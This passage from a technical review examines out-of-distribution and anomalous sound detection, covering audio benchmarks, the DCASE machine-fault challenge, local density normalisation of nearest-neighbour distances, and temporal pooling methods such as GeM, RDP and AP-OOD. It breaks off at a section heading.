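The main tests nevertheless all use images, comparing the method with 11 others on three OpenOOD benchmarks. With small photographs as the ID data, the average FPR95 on near-OOD images fell from 61.34% to 31.67%. The audio test, in an appendix, has two results on Kinetics-Sound. Ordinary training gave an FPR95 of 76.95% and an AUROC of 69.67%, and the new method gave 69.20% and 73.48%.

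Xu and Yang conclude that their method generalises well beyond images. It seems to help, but the improved detector still accepts more than two thirds of the unfamiliar sounds. The gain of under eight points is hard to judge because the figures are averages over several runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied. The appendix refers to an earlier paper for the set-up and does not compare the method with a competing detector, so it is unclear whether nearest neighbours would have done better.

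The leaderboard may partly explain why the audio test was so short. Xu and Yang took the image results for all 11 competing methods from OpenOOD, but they would have had to run every method themselves to make the same comparison on audio. If this is typical, low interest in audio leads to the lack of a shared benchmark, which in turn helps keep interest low.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also puts its audio test in an appendix, as a check on a method designed for images, and Hofmann and colleagues use audio to show that their text method works on other kinds of data. Audio researchers, in turn, borrow from image research. Pham and colleagues, for example, adapted a network that finds objects in two-dimensional pictures to find events along a one-dimensional timeline.

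Hendrycks and Gimpel warned early on that results from vision alone might not transfer, and they asked others to test new detectors on a variety of tasks. But the basic datasets they suggested were handwritten digits, small photographs, film reviews and tweets, with no audio, even though they had run experiments on speech themselves.

All of this is evidence about the order in which researchers take up different kinds of data, and it does not show that the methods are hard to apply to sound. Bukhsh and Saeed needed only a spectrogram and an image network to run Sun and colleagues' algorithm on audio.

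### Is sound harder to work with?

Researchers also point to properties of sound itself. Pham and colleagues write that, compared with what a camera records, sound events typically overlap, are ambiguous and depend on context. These properties may well make detection harder, but that alone would not explain why fewer people study it, because hard problems can also attract researchers.

Sridhar and Cartwright's experiment measured how much overlap matters. They mixed recordings from 89 classes into soundscapes, with one to four sounds in each, and cut out one-second clips. In the harder version of the task, they trained a classifier on 53 or 54 of the classes. A detector then had to decide whether a clip contained any sound from the remaining classes. They compared three kinds of input, each with a threshold on the classifier's highest output:

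| Input to the classifier | Accuracy at detecting unknown sounds |
|---|---|
| The mixed clip | 57.4% |
| Sounds separated by a neural network | 54.3% |
| The original sounds before mixing | 61.1% |

Even perfect separation raised accuracy by less than four points, about as much as accuracy varied between different choices of unknown classes. Real separation made the result slightly worse. Overlap reduced recognition of known sounds far more, with a mean average precision of 0.400 for mixed clips and 0.590 for the original sounds. So in this experiment, most of the difficulty in detecting an unknown sound remained when that sound was alone. Sridhar and Cartwright think that better audio representations may be needed. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Sridhar and Cartwright set the thresholds using clips that included unknown classes and gave the systems the true number of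 sounds in each clip where it was needed.

The variable length of recordings is a weaker explanation. Bukhsh and Saeed mention it when they discuss their results, and turning a long recording into one embedding can discard useful information. But sentences vary in length too, and researchers can choose audio datasets with clips of nearly equal length, as Hofmann and colleagues did. There seems to be no direct evidence that variable length has discouraged researchers from studying audio.

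The boundaries between sound classes can be unclear in time, since rain or traffic may have no obvious beginning or end. *Audio Diarization* (2026), which describes a system for finding sounds of unknown classes in a recording, avoids this problem by testing on cows, frogs, hens, pigs, sheep and crows, and leaving out background sounds without clear limits. The boundaries can also be unclear in meaning, because one label may include another, so Sridhar and Cartwright used only the most specific labels in a large hierarchy of sounds. These precautions show that unclear boundaries create work for anyone who builds a test, but not that the work is greater than for images, since ImageNet's variety causes similar trouble.

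Recording conditions cause a more serious problem, because they often change along with the content. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier of 24 kinds of wildlife sound receives recordings from the Zambezi Valley, where none of the 24 occurs. A good classifier should be uncertain about all of these recordings. But the place and its background noise are also new, so low confidence would not show whether the cause was the unfamiliar animals or the unfamiliar setting. *Perch 2.0* (2025), a model for animal sounds, has a related problem. Its training recordings focus on individual animals, while people often use such models on recordings of a whole landscape. Researchers on animal sounds recognised this kind of shift more than ten years ago.

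Image researchers have the same difficulty, but they have built a test for it. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" version in which the ID images also include altered versions, such as blurred ones, that the detector should still accept. All the detectors tested performed much worse on this than on the standard version. An audio equivalent would include coughs from many rooms and microphones in the ID data, and use other sounds from the same rooms and microphones as the OOD data.

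A simpler remedy, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also suggests, is to hold out some classes of a single dataset, as researchers could do with the English keywords in MSWC. The random split of ESC-50 does this easily, but the model in that test was CLAP, which was trained on a large collection of sounds and their descriptions. Its training data may have included many of the "unfamiliar" sounds. If every team draws its own 25 classes at random, their tests will differ, so somebody would still have to publish one split and persuade the others to use it.

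## Can nearest-neighbour distances find faulty machines when normal sounds vary?

Nearest-neighbour distances can find some faulty machines, but they work much worse when the normal recordings come from two different conditions. A distance that is ordinary in one condition may indicate a fault in the other. Dividing each distance by the spacing of the normal recordings nearby partly corrects for this. Even so, the best systems on tests of this kind from 2022 to 2025 have combined scores of about 63% to 72%, where guessing scores 50%.

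### The DCASE task

Most of the evidence comes from Task 2 of the yearly DCASE challenge, which Nishida and colleagues organise. Participants receive recordings of a machine working normally, but none of a faulty one, to train a system that gives every new recording an anomaly score. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* that the lack of faulty recordings is realistic because faults are rare, and recording them means damaging expensive machines on purpose or waiting for them to break.

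The 2020 challenge had six machine types, including fans, pumps, valves and toy cars, with roughly 1,000 normal clips for each individual machine and no deliberate change of conditions. Since 2022 the usual reference set has been 990 normal clips from a source condition and only 10 from a target condition. The conditions may differ in machine speed or load, microphone position, or background noise. The test has 50 normal and 50 faulty clips from each condition. These clips aren't labelled by condition, so one threshold has to work for both. Since 2023 the final test has also used different machine types from the development data, so participants can't tune a system to a particular machine.

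For each machine, the organisers compute a source AUC, a target AUC and a pAUC. The source AUC compares the normal source clips with all the faulty clips, from both conditions. The target AUC does the same with the normal target clips, and the pAUC covers only low false-alarm rates. The official score is the harmonic mean of these numbers over all machines. A machine with a source AUC of 70%, a target AUC of 65% and a pAUC of 55% would get 62.7%. This score is closer to the chance of ranking a faulty clip above a normal one, with extra weight on the normal clips most easily mistaken for faulty ones, than to the share of faults the system catches. Scores from 2020 aren't comparable with these, partly because that challenge had no second condition.

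### Encoders that learn without labels

Many recent systems take an existing encoder trained on general audio and use the thousand normal clips only as a reference set. Researchers call these systems training-free because they do not train a network on machine sounds.

Wilkinghoff and Tan compare four of these encoders: BEATs, EAT, OpenL3 and Dasheng. All four are self-supervised, meaning they were trained on unlabelled sound using a task whose answers come from the data itself. BEATs, for example, was trained to predict hidden parts of a spectrogram from the visible parts. OpenL3 was trained to match sounds with images from the same video. Each encoder turns a recording into a sequence of embeddings, which the system must combine into one vector, usually by averaging.

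The choice of encoder matters a great deal. In *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the encoder and kept the detector the same. Their anomaly score is the cosine distance to the single nearest normal clip, so $k = 1$. They fine-tuned each encoder to tell machine types and operating conditions apart, so their method is not training-free. BEATs scored 64.5% on the final-test machines of DCASE 2024, even though the data used to pre-train such encoders contain almost no machine sounds. The next best encoder scored 61.0%, and none of the six speech encoders exceeded 58.7%.

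Han and colleagues handle the two conditions by running one detector on the source references and another on the target references, and keeping the lower of the two distances. With one neighbour and unscaled distances, this is the same as running a single detector on the combined set, because the lower distance is the distance to the nearest clip in either set. Their fine-tuned BEATs still did no worse on the target condition, with a source AUC of 68.7% and a target AUC of 71.3% on those machines. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal sounds and treats a poor reconstruction as a fault, scored 71.5% and 50.6%.

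### Why raw distances fail

Suppose that neighbouring reference clips lie 0.05 apart in the source condition and 0.30 apart in the target condition. Four test clips might then look like this:

| Test clip | Distance to nearest reference | Spacing of references there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, source | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Faulty, source | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Normal, target | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
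| Faulty, target | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |

The normal target clip has a larger raw distance (0.30) than the faulty source clip (0.15), so any threshold low enough to catch the source fault also flags the normal target clip. Within each condition, the faulty clip has a larger distance than the normal one. The target AUC is still only 50%, because it compares the normal target clip with both faults, and the source fault has a smaller distance than that clip. With the ratios, both normal clips score 1 and both faults score above 1, so a single threshold separates them.

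The references could be this unevenly spaced because there are so few target clips. The k-NN distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$ as the number of references $n$ grows, where $m$ is the local dimension of the data. If the two conditions produced equally varied sounds, having 99 times fewer target clips would make their distances 2.5 times larger for $m = 5$ and 1.26 times larger for $m = 20$. The encoder could also be a cause. Wilkinghoff and colleagues point out that a network trained mostly on source recordings tends to pack them into compact clusters and may spread target recordings quite differently.

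The effect is large in real data. Across five systems and the DCASE datasets from 2022 to 2025, Wilkinghoff and colleagues measured an average score of 65.0% on the source condition with raw distances, but only 52.8% on the target condition, barely better than guessing. Autoencoders can also have this problem. On one of the 2026 development machines, the simpler of Nishida and colleagues' two autoencoder baselines had a source AUC of 75.6% and a target AUC of 37.9%, so it usually gave normal target clips higher anomaly scores than clips of faults.

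### Dividing by the spacing around the reference clip

Wilkinghoff and colleagues' remedy is local density normalisation. In its simplest form, the score of a test clip $x$ is

$$A(x) = \min_{y} \frac{d(x, y)}{d(y, y_1)}$$

where $y$ runs over all reference clips and $y_1$ is the reference clip closest to $y$. This is the ratio in the table. More generally, the denominator adds up the distances from $y$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours. A variant subtracts this quantity instead of dividing by it. The denominators do not depend on the test clip, so the system can compute them once, in advance, and detection takes no longer than before.

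The method divides each distance before searching for the minimum, and this order can change which reference it picks. For example, a normal target clip might lie 0.25 from a source reference and 0.30 from a target reference. The source reference is nearer, but its ratio is 0.25/0.05 = 5, while the target reference has a ratio of 1, so the method correctly compares the clip with the target reference. The local outlier factor also adjusts for density, but it chooses neighbours by raw distance first and would use the source reference here.

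The method needs no labels for the two conditions, but it detects faults less well around isolated references. In the example, a fault that lies 0.30 from a target reference gets a ratio of 1 and looks normal. An odd recording in the reference set also does more harm, because its large spacing makes a wide region around it look familiar. Two nearly identical reference clips have the opposite effect. Their spacing is close to zero, so even a small distance from them gives a large ratio.

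### What cancels and what remains

Wilkinghoff and Tan analyse a different version of the normalisation, which divides by the mean distance from the *test* clip to its $K$ nearest references. Their density formula for k-NN distances shows what this achieves. Without its random term, the formula splits into a local length scale $s(x)$ and a factor that depends on the neighbour's rank $j$:

$$d_j(x) \approx s(x)\, j^{1/m(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \bigl(n\,\rho(x)\,V_{m(x)}\bigr)^{-1/m(x)}$$

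As before, $n$ is the size of the reference set, $\rho(x)$ the local density and $V_{m(x)}$ the unit-ball volume. Averaging over the first $K$ neighbours gives

$$\bar{d}_K(x) \approx s(x) \cdot \frac{1 + 2^{1/m(x)} + \dots + K^{1/m(x)}}{K}$$

Dividing the $k$-th distance by this mean removes $s(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{d_k(x)}{\bar{d}_K(x)} \approx \frac{K\,k^{1/m(x)}}{1 + 2^{1/m(x)} + \dots + K^{1/m(x)}}$$

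The density, the size of the reference set and the volume have all cancelled, but the ratio still depends on the local dimension. For $k = 1$ and $K = 2$, the settings in Wilkinghoff and Tan's experiments, the ratio is 0.931 in dimension 5 and 0.983 in dimension 20. The raw distances for the same two dimensions can easily differ by a factor of almost three. The normalisation removes the main part of the mismatch between the source and target conditions if they have the same dimension, but some of it remains if their dimensions differ.

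Cancelling $n$, the number of reference clips, also helps, because a larger reference set can make raw distances *less* comparable between different kinds of normal sound. Ten times as many clips would shrink the raw distances to 63% of their former size where the dimension is 5, but only to 89% where it is 20.

The same reasoning works for the original version, if the test clip and its reference come from a region with uniform density and dimension. Both distances then have the same scale, and only their random terms, $U_x$ and $U_y$, differ:

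$$\frac{d(x, y)}{d(y, y_1)} \approx \left( \frac{U_x}{U_y} \right)^{1/m}$$

Normal clips get ratios around 1 at any density, but the ratios scatter less in regions of higher dimension. If the random terms differ by a factor of four, the ratio is 1.32 in five dimensions and 1.07 in twenty. A threshold that suits a five-dimensional region would therefore be too lenient in a twenty-dimensional one.

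Both versions are called local density normalisation, although they can give very different scores. In the earlier example, with the faulty source clip at 0.15 and the normal target clip at 0.30, suppose the second-nearest references are 0.16 and 0.35 away. Wilkinghoff and Tan's formula with $K = 2$ gives 0.968 for the fault and 0.923 for the normal clip. The fault still scores higher, but the margin is tiny compared with 3 against 1. If the fault's second-nearest reference were 0.20 away instead, its score would drop to 0.857, below the normal clip's.

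With $k = 1$, this ratio cannot exceed 1, however strange the sound, because the distance to the nearest neighbour cannot be greater than the average distance to the nearest few. With $K = 1$ it is always exactly 1, so the formula needs at least two neighbours. The original version works with one, and its inventors recommend using only one unless there is a good reason to use more.

That recommendation comes from experiments on the final-test machines of DCASE 2024, where the original version's performance dropped quickly as $K$ increased. One likely reason is that each target clip has only nine other target clips as possible neighbours, so with $K$ at ten or more, the sum has to include source clips and no longer measures the spacing of the target condition. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on making the normalisation more robust, proposes detecting "cluster exits".

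### Measured gains

Wilkinghoff and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives. The table gives average scores over five systems, one of them an ensemble, on the DCASE datasets from 2022 to 2025:

| Scoring method | Source | Target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw nearest-neighbour distance | 65.0 | 52.8 | 58.2 |
| Replacing the source clips with 16 cluster centres | 62.1 | 55.6 | 59.2 |
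| Local outlier factor | 59.5 | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Adding artificial target clips by interpolation | 63.9 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Standardising the scores within each condition | 61.9 | 58.9 | 61.4 |
| Normalisation by ratio | 61.0 | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| Normalisation by difference | 62.4 | 60.5 | 62.0 |

Every method improves performance on the target condition but worsens it on the source condition. Normalisation gives the best balance, gaining about eight points on the target and losing three or four on the source. Standardising the scores comes close, but it requires knowing each clip's condition and having all the test clips at once, so a factory could not use it on recordings as they arrive.

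The local outlier factor beats raw distance here, but it did far worse than nearest neighbours in Bukhsh and Saeed's tests on vocal sounds. The two results are compatible because uneven density is a bigger problem here, with 990 clips from one condition and 10 from another, than in their tests, which had six classes of similar size.

Normalisation can help even without domain shift. The DCASE 2020 data have none, and normalisation still considerably improved the three systems with off-the-shelf encoders, presumably because normal sounds from a single condition also form clusters of different density. But it clearly worsened results for OpenL3 on the final-test machines of 2024 and for BEATs on the development machines of 2025, and Wilkinghoff and colleagues do not know why.

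Wilkinghoff and Tan found smaller gains on the same four years of data. They combined the four encoders with 52 ways of pooling to make 208 systems, then used several rules to choose a system for each machine without any examples of faults. On the development machines, normalisation raised the AUC of the chosen system by 1.70 points under one rule and by 2.13 under another. Part of this gain came from choosing better systems, since the best system for each machine gained only about 1.2 points and the average system about 1.0.

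These numbers are not directly comparable with the 3.8-point gain in the table (from 58.2% to 62.0%), because the table's harmonic mean gives extra weight to low values and normalisation improves the low target scores most. Overall, normalisation usually helps by a few points at most. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan gained less from better pooling, at most one point on average over the four encoders. *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling* (2026) draws the same comparison in its title.

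### Training-free and trained systems

Trained systems usually learn to tell machines and operating conditions apart, because this teaches them to focus on the machine and ignore irrelevant noise. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan compared published trained and training-free systems with their own training-free ones, which use normalisation and improved pooling. The first three columns of figures average the scores on the development and final-test machines. The last two cover only the final-test machines, for which the challenge winners had to submit their answers blind.

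| Dataset | BEATs, training-free | Han and colleagues, trained | Best trained | BEATs, final test | Challenge winner, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCASE 2020 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| DCASE 2022 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 71.0 |
| DCASE 2023 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 67.0 |
| DCASE 2024 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 66.2 |
| DCASE 2025 | 63.2 | – | 62.4 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

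Trained systems outperform the training-free system on the first four datasets, by 3.6 to 7.6 points. But on DCASE 2025, the training-free system scores 63.2%, compared with 62.4% for the best trained system and 61.2% for the challenge winner.

The two-point lead over the winner is weak evidence, because most of it comes from the development machines, where BEATs is 3.1 points ahead. Although the method is training-free, Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan used the labelled faults in the development data to choose their pooling settings. On the final-test machines, which they did not use for tuning, the lead is 0.8 points. With seven machines and 200 test clips for each, a difference that small could easily be chance. They also had the benefit of working after the challenge was over.

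An ensemble that Wilkinghoff and colleagues trained from scratch scored about 94% on DCASE 2020 but only 56.5% on the final-test machines of 2024. BEATs, used without further training, scored 62.4% on the same 2024 machines with the same normalisation. Some machines in the 2024 data have their own background noise, so a network can learn to identify a machine by that noise and ignore the sound of the machine itself. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan suggest the same explanation for the 2025 results.

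This seems to be a weakness of some training methods more than of training in general. Han and colleagues started from a pre-trained encoder and trained only a small number of added weights, to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. Their system scored 65.5% on the final-test machines of 2024, nine points more than the ensemble. Both systems use nearest-neighbour distances, so the comparison is mainly between ways of obtaining embeddings.

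### Two microphones in 2026

The 2026 challenge addresses background noise by giving every recording two channels, one from a microphone near the machine and one from a microphone farther away. The far microphone picks up more noise relative to the machine's sound, so a system can use it to work out which parts of the sound to ignore. In 2025 the organisers instead supplied recordings of either the machine without noise or the noise without the machine. Nishida and colleagues note that a factory can make such recordings only if it can stop the machine or the noise, while a second microphone works even when the factory can stop neither.

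The reference set still has 990 source clips and 10 target clips. The final test uses five new machine types: a toy drone, an electric toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a blower used as a dust collector. The noise comes from real factories and suburbs, but the organisers played it through loudspeakers in a laboratory. They simulated the recordings for five of the seven development machines by measuring how sound travels from the machine and the loudspeakers to each microphone and applying those measurements to existing recordings. Good results on these machines may therefore not carry over fully to a real factory.

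The two baselines ignore the second microphone. Their combined scores on the development machines, calculated from their published results, are about 57% and 58%. Entrants who used pre-trained encoders, some of whom also used local density normalisation, reported between 63% and 67% on the same machines. One team left out an adaptive form of this normalisation because it lowered the pAUC.

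## How should a recording that changes over time become one point?

Most nearest-neighbour detectors for audio average a recording's embeddings over time and compare the averages. Averaging works well for a steady hum but can hide a brief fault. Pooling methods that give unusual moments more weight help only a little.

### Why an encoder produces a sequence

An encoder produces many embeddings because it processes a recording in pieces. OpenL3, for example, takes one-second windows that start every 0.1 seconds, so a ten-second recording becomes 91 embeddings of 512 numbers each. BEATs cuts the spectrogram into patches along both time and frequency, and gives each patch its own embedding. (MobileNet averages its features over the whole spectrogram inside the network, which makes its pooling easy to overlook.)

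A detector could keep all of these embeddings, but it would need much more memory and computation than with one embedding per recording. With OpenL3, 1,000 reference recordings have 91,000 embeddings, which take up about 186 megabytes instead of 2. Comparing every embedding of a new recording with every stored one takes 8.3 million distance computations instead of 1,000. Temporal pooling avoids this by combining the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of a recording's $T$ frames into one vector.

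### Four ways to pool

Mean pooling takes the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Max pooling keeps the largest value that each feature $j$ reaches at any time:

$$\text{Max}(x)_j = \max_{t}\, x_{t,j}$$

Generalised-mean (GeM) pooling lies between the two. It replaces negative values with zero, raises the rest to a power $p$, averages them and takes the $p$-th root:

$$\text{GeM}(x)_j = \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0, x_{t,j})^p \right)^{1/p}$$

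At $p = 1$ this is the mean of the non-negative values, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum.

Relative-deviation pooling (RDP), which Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan introduced, gives weights to whole frames instead of single features. It measures how far each frame lies from the recording's own average, $d_t = \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2$, and gives distant frames more weight:

$$\text{RDP}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, x_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{(1 + d_t / d_{\max})^{\gamma}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} (1 + d_s / d_{\max})^{\gamma}}$$

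Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance. At $\gamma = 0$ all frames have the same weight, so RDP is the mean. None of the four methods needs training or uses the order of the frames.

### One unusual frame in a hundred

Suppose a machine clicks once during a recording of 100 frames. One feature of the embedding is 5 in the frame with the click and 0 in the other 99, and all other features stay constant. The pooled value of that feature depends heavily on the method:

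| Pooling | Pooled value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 |
| RDP, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.10 |
| GeM, $p = 3$ | 1.08 |
| GeM, $p = 10$ | 3.15 |
| RDP, $\gamma = 10$ | 4.52 |
| Max | 5.00 |

Whether a shift of 0.05 is noticeable depends on how much normal recordings vary. Suppose the feature varies randomly around 0 in normal frames, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of 100 independent frames then has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the click shifts the mean by no more than two normal recordings ordinarily differ. The maximum of 100 normal frames is typically about 1.25, give or take 0.21, so a value near 5 stands out.

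Max pooling is worse at detecting a fault that lasts. If a worn bearing raises the same feature by 0.2 in every frame, the mean shifts by four standard deviations and the maximum by only about one. In practice, neighbouring frames overlap, so averaging removes less noise than in this example. The best pooling method therefore depends on the fault, which nobody knows in advance.

RDP divides by the largest deviation, so some frame always counts as fully unusual, even in a recording that barely changes. At $\gamma = 19$, a frame with 80% of the largest deviation gets only 14% of the top frame's weight. In a steady recording, the result may then depend on a few frames that stand out only by chance.

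### Measured gains

Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan compared these methods on five DCASE datasets with four encoders. Each system scored a recording by its distance to the single nearest normal recording, with local density normalisation. These are the average scores in percent, including a combination that uses the RDP weights inside GeM with $p = 3$, and a form of learned attention:

| Pooling | OpenL3 | BEATs | EAT | Dasheng |
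|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64.65 | 67.01 | 65.63 | 63.10 |
| Max | 64.29 | 68.12 | 64.30 | 62.87 |
| GeM | 65.40 | 68.18 | 65.69 | 63.72 |
| RDP | 64.80 | 68.72 | 65.62 | 64.64 |
| RDP with GeM | 65.26 | 68.71 | 65.69 | 64.59 |
| Learned attention | 63.02 | 67.03 | 61.90 | 62.02 |

RDP improved BEATs by 1.71 points, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.70, and Dasheng by about as much. It made no difference for EAT. The combined method raised the average score across the four encoders from 65.10% to 66.06%.

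Part of that gain comes from tuning $\gamma$ on labelled faults separately for each encoder. With the same settings for all encoders, the combined method scored 65.76%. Separate tuning only raised GeM's score from 65.73% to 65.75%, so GeM seems the safer choice for someone with a new encoder and no recordings of faults.

EAT gained nothing from the pooling, probably because of how the researchers prepared its embeddings. They suppressed values below 0.1 and compressed values above 0.5, which may have left less variation over time for the pooling to use. Before this step, max pooling beat mean pooling (63.33% to 62.87%), but afterwards it was 1.3 points behind. The best $\gamma$ for EAT was 1, which is close to plain averaging, compared with 19 for BEATs. The preparation improved EAT's mean-pooled score by 2.76 points, more than any encoder gained from a change of pooling.

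The choice of scoring rule can also matter more than pooling. *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling* tested four scoring rules with three pooling methods (mean, GeM and max), using BEATs on the seven development machines of DCASE 2023. Changing the scoring rule moved the AUC in the target condition by an average of 13.8 points, compared with 3.2 for changing the pooling. The fan raised the first average because its AUC moved by 48 points, but the scoring rule mattered more on six of the seven machines. Pooling still made a large difference in a few cases. With a density-normalised distance, switching from mean to max raised the valve's AUC from 52.4% to 61.1%, which makes sense if valve faults show up in brief movements. The study did not include RDP.

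### Why learned attention did worse

Learned attention also computes a weighted average of the frames, but a small neural network computes the weights. In the experiment by Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan, this network had one hidden layer of 128 units and gave every frame a score, which a softmax turned into weights. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the network together with a classifier that recognised each machine and its operating condition from the pooled vector. Learned attention averaged 63.5% over the four encoders, 1.6 points below mean pooling.

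With BEATs, attention raised the development score on the 2022 data from 64.22% to 69.39% and the final-test score from 63.25% to 65.33%. On the final-test machines of 2024, it lowered the score from 60.28% to 54.92%. The likely reason is that background noise from some of the 2024 machines distorted what the network learned, as it may have done in other trained systems. The attention may have learned to give most weight to the moments when that noise is clearest, which need not be those when a fault would be audible. Nobody checked which frames the network weighted most.

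Learned pooling can work better when the encoder is trained with it. *AnoPatch* (2024) fine-tunes BEATs with a learned attention layer, then uses the distance to the nearest normal recording, as the training-free systems do. It scored 65.6% on the 2024 final-test machines, compared with 60.1% for training-free BEATs with the combined pooling. Since the encoder changed too, the pooling may account for little of the improvement.

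### When the averages are identical

Averaging can also fail when nothing in the recording is brief. Hofmann and colleagues show this with a toy example in which every sequence has two embeddings of two numbers each. In familiar sequences, one embedding lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar sequences, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can tell them apart.

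The other three pooling methods also fail here. Each feature is 1 once and −1 once in both kinds of sequence, so max pooling gives (1, 1) for both, and GeM also gives the same vector for both. These two methods pool each feature separately, so they lose the information about which values occurred together. RDP weights whole frames, but the two embeddings are equally far from their average, so they get equal weights and the result is the mean again.

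Hofmann and colleagues' remedy, AP-OOD, is a different form of learned attention. It learns a vector $w$, called a query, and gives more weight to embeddings that point in the same direction:

$$\bar{z} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{S} e^{\beta\, w^\top z_r}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how selective the weights are. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the embedding at (1, 1) in a familiar sequence gets 98% of the weight, so the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). In an unfamiliar sequence, both embeddings are at right angles to $w$ and get 50% each, so the pooled vector is (0, 0), and the two kinds of sequence are now easy to separate.

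The full method uses $M$ queries. For each query $w_j$, it pools the new sequence into $\bar{z}_j$ and all the training embeddings together into a prototype $\mu_j$, and then adds up the squared differences along the queries:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( w_j^\top \bar{z}_j - w_j^\top \mu_j \right)^2$$

In the toy example, $d^2$ is close to 0 for familiar sequences and about 3.7 for unfamiliar ones. Training adjusts the queries to make $d^2$ small on familiar sequences. Setting every query to zero would achieve this, so the training objective also subtracts $\sum_j \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$, which penalises short queries. The basic version needs no class labels or unfamiliar examples. Unlike the attention that did poorly on machine faults, it learns what familiar recordings have in common instead of what distinguishes one machine from another.

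### AP-OOD on machine sounds

Hofmann and colleagues developed AP-OOD for text, where its benefit varied a lot between models. Compared with the best earlier result on the input embeddings, it lowered the average FPR95 from 27.84% to 4.67% for a model that summarises news articles, but only from 80.27% to 75.25% for a translation model.

In their test on seven familiar and eight unfamiliar machine types, the encoder turned each recording into 128 embeddings, and AP-OOD used 128 heads with eight queries each. Nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 57.11% and the Mahalanobis distance 84.39%, compared with 22.35% for AP-OOD and 36.43% for MSP. (What this implies for choosing a detector is a separate matter.)

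The gap to nearest neighbours reflects more than pooling, because AP-OOD also compares a recording with learned prototypes instead of individual training recordings. The Mahalanobis distance is a closer comparison. When $\beta$ is zero, all embeddings get equal weight, and if there are also as many queries as features, AP-OOD's distance becomes the Mahalanobis distance between averages. Learned pooling probably accounts for much of the improvement from 84.39% to 22.35%, though AP-OOD also had far more queries than that special case allows.

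The test provides little evidence about detecting brief faults, because a different type of machine sounds different for the whole recording and the detector did not have to find one odd moment. The reported standard deviations also leave out some of the uncertainty. They are zero for nearest neighbours and MSP over the five runs, which suggests that all runs used the same trained encoder and retrained only AP-OOD.

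### Matching pieces instead of whole recordings

A detector can skip pooling and look for the nearest neighbour of each frame or patch separately. This solves the toy example without any training, since each unfamiliar embedding lies a distance of 2 from the closest familiar one. It would fail if every frame or patch were familiar and only their combination was new. The detector also has to turn many distances into one score. Taking the largest helps find a brief event, but each additional frame or patch adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent patches has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 40% of normal recordings will trigger an alarm. The threshold therefore has to be set from the scores of whole recordings.

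Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues (2025), in *From Vision to Sound*, tested PatchCore, an image method that matches each patch with its nearest normal patch. In one test they mixed sounds such as breaking glass and barking dogs into recordings of city noise. PatchCore's AUROC was 90.6%, the best of four methods. It could also indicate when the added sound occurred, with an AUROC of 82.9%. Car horns were listed as both normal and anomalous, so a perfect score may not have been possible.

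On real machine faults, PatchCore did much worse. Its AUROC was 59.6% for fans, 59.3% for pumps, 76.2% for slide rails and 67.1% for valves, and a simple autoencoder beat it on all but the valves. One would expect this pattern if patch matching suits short, distinct events better than gradual changes in a machine's sound. But Barusco and colleagues did not test pooled embeddings from the same encoder, so we cannot tell whether pooling would have been better or worse. *Towards Few-Shot Training-Free Anomaly Sound Detection* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also uses patches, and reports that a few reference recordings are sometimes enough to beat models trained on the full dataset.

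Compressing the stored collection may make storage less of an obstacle. *PaAno+* (2026), which detects anomalies in time series such as sensor readings, groups its stored patches into clusters and keeps only the patch closest to each centre. Keeping 10% of the patches barely changed accuracy, and even 1% was enough for stable results. The same may not hold for the DCASE data, where careless compression could remove most of the ten recordings from the target condition.

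A compromise that takes less computation is to pool over time but keep the frequency bands separate. *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (Saengthong and Shinozaki, 2026) splits each BEATs embedding into eight bands, finds the nearest reference for each band and averages the eight distances. The low hum of a normal recording may resemble one reference and its background hiss another, whereas matching the whole vector requires a single reference that fits both. On the same five datasets, this method raised the average score for BEATs from 65.6% to 69.1%. Averaging the scores from mean and max pooling, without separate bands, raised it only to 66.1%, and combining the two methods raised it to 69.5%.

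For BEATs, preserving frequency detail helped about seven times as much as changing the temporal pooling. For simple spectrogram features, it helped less, by 2.7 points. Matching bands separately could miss a fault that combines a normal low band with a normal high band in a way that never occurs in healthy machines, because the fault would get a low score. Averaging the bands worked better than using the most unusual one, so most of these faults apparently affect more than one band.

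### Clip length and choice of layer

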